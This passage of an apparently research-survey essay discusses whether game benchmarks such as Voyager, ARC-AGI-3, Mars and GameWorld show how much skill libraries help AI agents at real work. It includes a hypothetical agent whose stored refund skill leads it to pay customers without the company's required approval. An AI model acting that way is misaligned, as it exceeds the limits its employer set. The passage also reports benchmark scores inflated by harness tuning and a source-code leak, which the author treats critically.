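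Both changes improved the agent's memory, which matters for judging skill libraries. A library of notes and programs could raise the score dramatically in a harness that discards most of what the agent has worked out, but add almost nothing in one that already keeps it. Voyager's library was its only record of the programs it had written, and in ContinualSkillBench an ordinary history produced nearly all the gain. A game result for a library is therefore hard to interpret unless the comparison agent also has a good memory.

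Designers can also fit a harness to particular games. The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It was built to show that a perfect score on these games need not be evidence of intelligence. Luo and colleagues describe a more serious system, Kepler, which writes its theories about a game as programs and checks them against what has happened. With Claude Opus 5, it reached 100% on all 25 public games, but only in final replays after its designer had developed it on those same games. The designer also reported a perfect run that was invalid because of a leak of the games' source code. A skill library tuned on the tasks used to test it would raise the same doubts.

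### What if the model already knows the rules?

Voyager uses GPT-4, whose training data included a great deal about Minecraft. Some of Voyager's success may therefore come from prior knowledge of the game, and the training data would not cover a company's internal procedures in the same way. One way to test how much prior knowledge matters is to change the rules of a familiar game.

*Mars* (2024) modifies Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, much as in Minecraft. Crafter's ordinary rules mostly match common sense, so a language model can play partly from what it already knows. Mars changes the terrain, the rules of survival and which tasks must come before others. In one example described in *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), placing a table requires two diamonds, so a player who expects to build a table early and use it to make the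 tools for mining diamonds has to get diamonds another way.

Agents did worse in Mars than in the ordinary game. When the dependencies between tasks had changed, giving the agent extra common-sense knowledge lowered its performance further. The paper suggests that this knowledge made it harder for the agent to accept rules that contradicted it.

A stored skill could do the same kind of damage. Suppose an agent has a skill for issuing refunds that follows the usual practice of paying the customer first and notifying finance afterwards. At a company that requires approval before any payment, the agent would confidently pay without approval. It might have checked the policy if it didn't have the skill.

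Agents can also struggle when the details of a task change but its rules stay the same. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had agents play ten episodes of each game, either all identical or with different visible details but the same underlying rule. Several agents learned much more slowly when the details changed, while those running on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 slowed down less. Some of the weaker ones remembered which menu position had worked but not why, so they kept choosing it after the menu's contents had moved.

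These experiments suggest a better test of a skill library than another map with the same recipes. Researchers would let the agent build its library under one set of rules, then change a few of those rules. They would measure how long the agent took to stop using outdated skills and whether it repaired them or wrote new ones. Repeating the test with an agent that has no library would show how much of the delay came from the stored skills and how much from the model's expectations.

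### Do games flatter a skill library?

A skill library probably looks more useful in Minecraft than it would be at work, because in the game failure has few consequences, the rules are fixed, and success is easy to verify. An office agent with the same design could safely make fewer attempts, its skills would go out of date, and it would have a less reliable way to check whether it had succeeded.

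Researchers can reset a game to the same starting point, which lets them compare an agent with and without a skill library under nearly identical conditions. Resets used this way improve the measurement without helping the agent. But an agent that can also reset during practice can try many versions of a skill from the same state, which is rarely possible with a live customer account.

On the other hand, game results may understate how much a skill library would help in real work, because the model already knows the game's rules. GPT-4 could write a program for most of Voyager's new tasks without the library, so the library added little beyond saving time. A model can't already know a company's private procedures, so having the right one written down could determine whether it succeeds. The large gains from curated skills on specialised SkillsBench tasks fit this explanation. People wrote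 those skills, however, so the results don't show that an agent could have written them itself.

No experiment has measured the size of each effect, so we can't adjust Voyager's result to estimate how much a skill library would help in an office. The direction of the biases is still useful. If a library doesn't help in a game with free retries and an exact check, it probably won't help in an office that has neither, unless the model already knew the game too well to need the library. Success in the same game is weaker evidence about offices, because the free retries and exact check may have caused it.

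### The case for games

Games let researchers run experiments that would be impractical in a real workplace. To measure what a skill library adds, they need many runs that differ only in whether the agent has the library. No company would do its quarterly accounts 30 times to make that comparison. In a game, the runs take only computing time, and each can start from the same state.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around these advantages, with 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The software pauses the game while the model thinks, so a slow model isn't penalised. It reads the game's internal state to decide whether the agent has succeeded, rather than relying on a language model's judgement of a screenshot. *GameWorld* reports that repeated runs of the whole benchmark gave similar results.

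Exact records also let researchers measure partial progress. Luo and colleagues list results from GameWorld in which the best agent made 41.9% of the possible progress on average but completed only 21.2% of the tasks. The progress score is useful for studying how agents learn because it reveals small improvements. The completion rate is usually more relevant to an employer, since a half-finished tax return, for example, may save someone time but can't be filed.

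New games are also fairly quick to make. Ying and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per game, including human feedback, so researchers can keep producing games that no model has trained on and no designer has tuned a harness for. Work tasks are harder to replace because they need real files, specialist knowledge and a reliable way to judge the result.

Long games also let an agent spend hundreds of rounds building a library while researchers record every skill it writes, calls or ignores. The researchers know the true state of the world throughout, so they can trace a failure to the program that caused it. In an office, people may dispute the true state, and a mistake may not come to light for months. Long games are therefore well suited to finding out how a library goes wrong, even when they can't show how much it is worth. The AI GameStore games last only two minutes, so they don't have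 this advantage.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result on its own games a major milestone, but adds that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

### Games beside measures of paid work

Building games is paid work, so tests of game development allow a rough comparison between playing and working. Luo and colleagues list results from two such tests. GameDevBench has 333 tasks in the Godot game engine, and its score is the share of tasks the agent completes on the first attempt. In GameCraft-Bench, agents build complete games, which are rated from 0 to 100.

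| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GameDevBench | GameCraft-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 68.8% | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not listed | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 63.7% | 60.5 |

The models rank in the same order on each benchmark, but the gaps between them differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra scores eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only five points higher on GameDevBench, where each score has a margin of error of about five points. Someone who relied on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol as a programmer. The harness probably explains part of the difference, since the GameDevBench tests ran in the companies' own coding tools. The reasoning-effort settings also differed.

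Models that perform similarly at playing games can also differ widely at developing them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed 21.2% of the GameWorld tasks and Kimi K2.5 completed 18.8%. On GameDevBench, Gemini completed 46.8% and Kimi 20.7%, again in different coding harnesses.

These tests are closer to a job than a puzzle game is, but they don't measure paid work, because nobody has to accept the result, pay for it or maintain it. SkillsBench has the same limit, although its tasks come from professional work. A measure of paid work would record whether the client accepted the result, how much of it someone had to redo, and how long people spent checking it. Checking can be a large part of the cost of paid work, and people may not keep up with it, as He and colleagues found with code review. Games need little checking by people because software checks each result.

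To test whether a library's benefit in games predicts its benefit at work, researchers would need to keep the model fixed and vary the agent's design. One version would have no memory between tasks, another would keep its history, and others would add libraries with different rules for testing and removing skills. Each version would attempt the same games and the same real jobs with equal budgets, and researchers would compare each design's gains in games with its gains at work. With only three designs, the gains would fall in the same order in both settings by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five designs.
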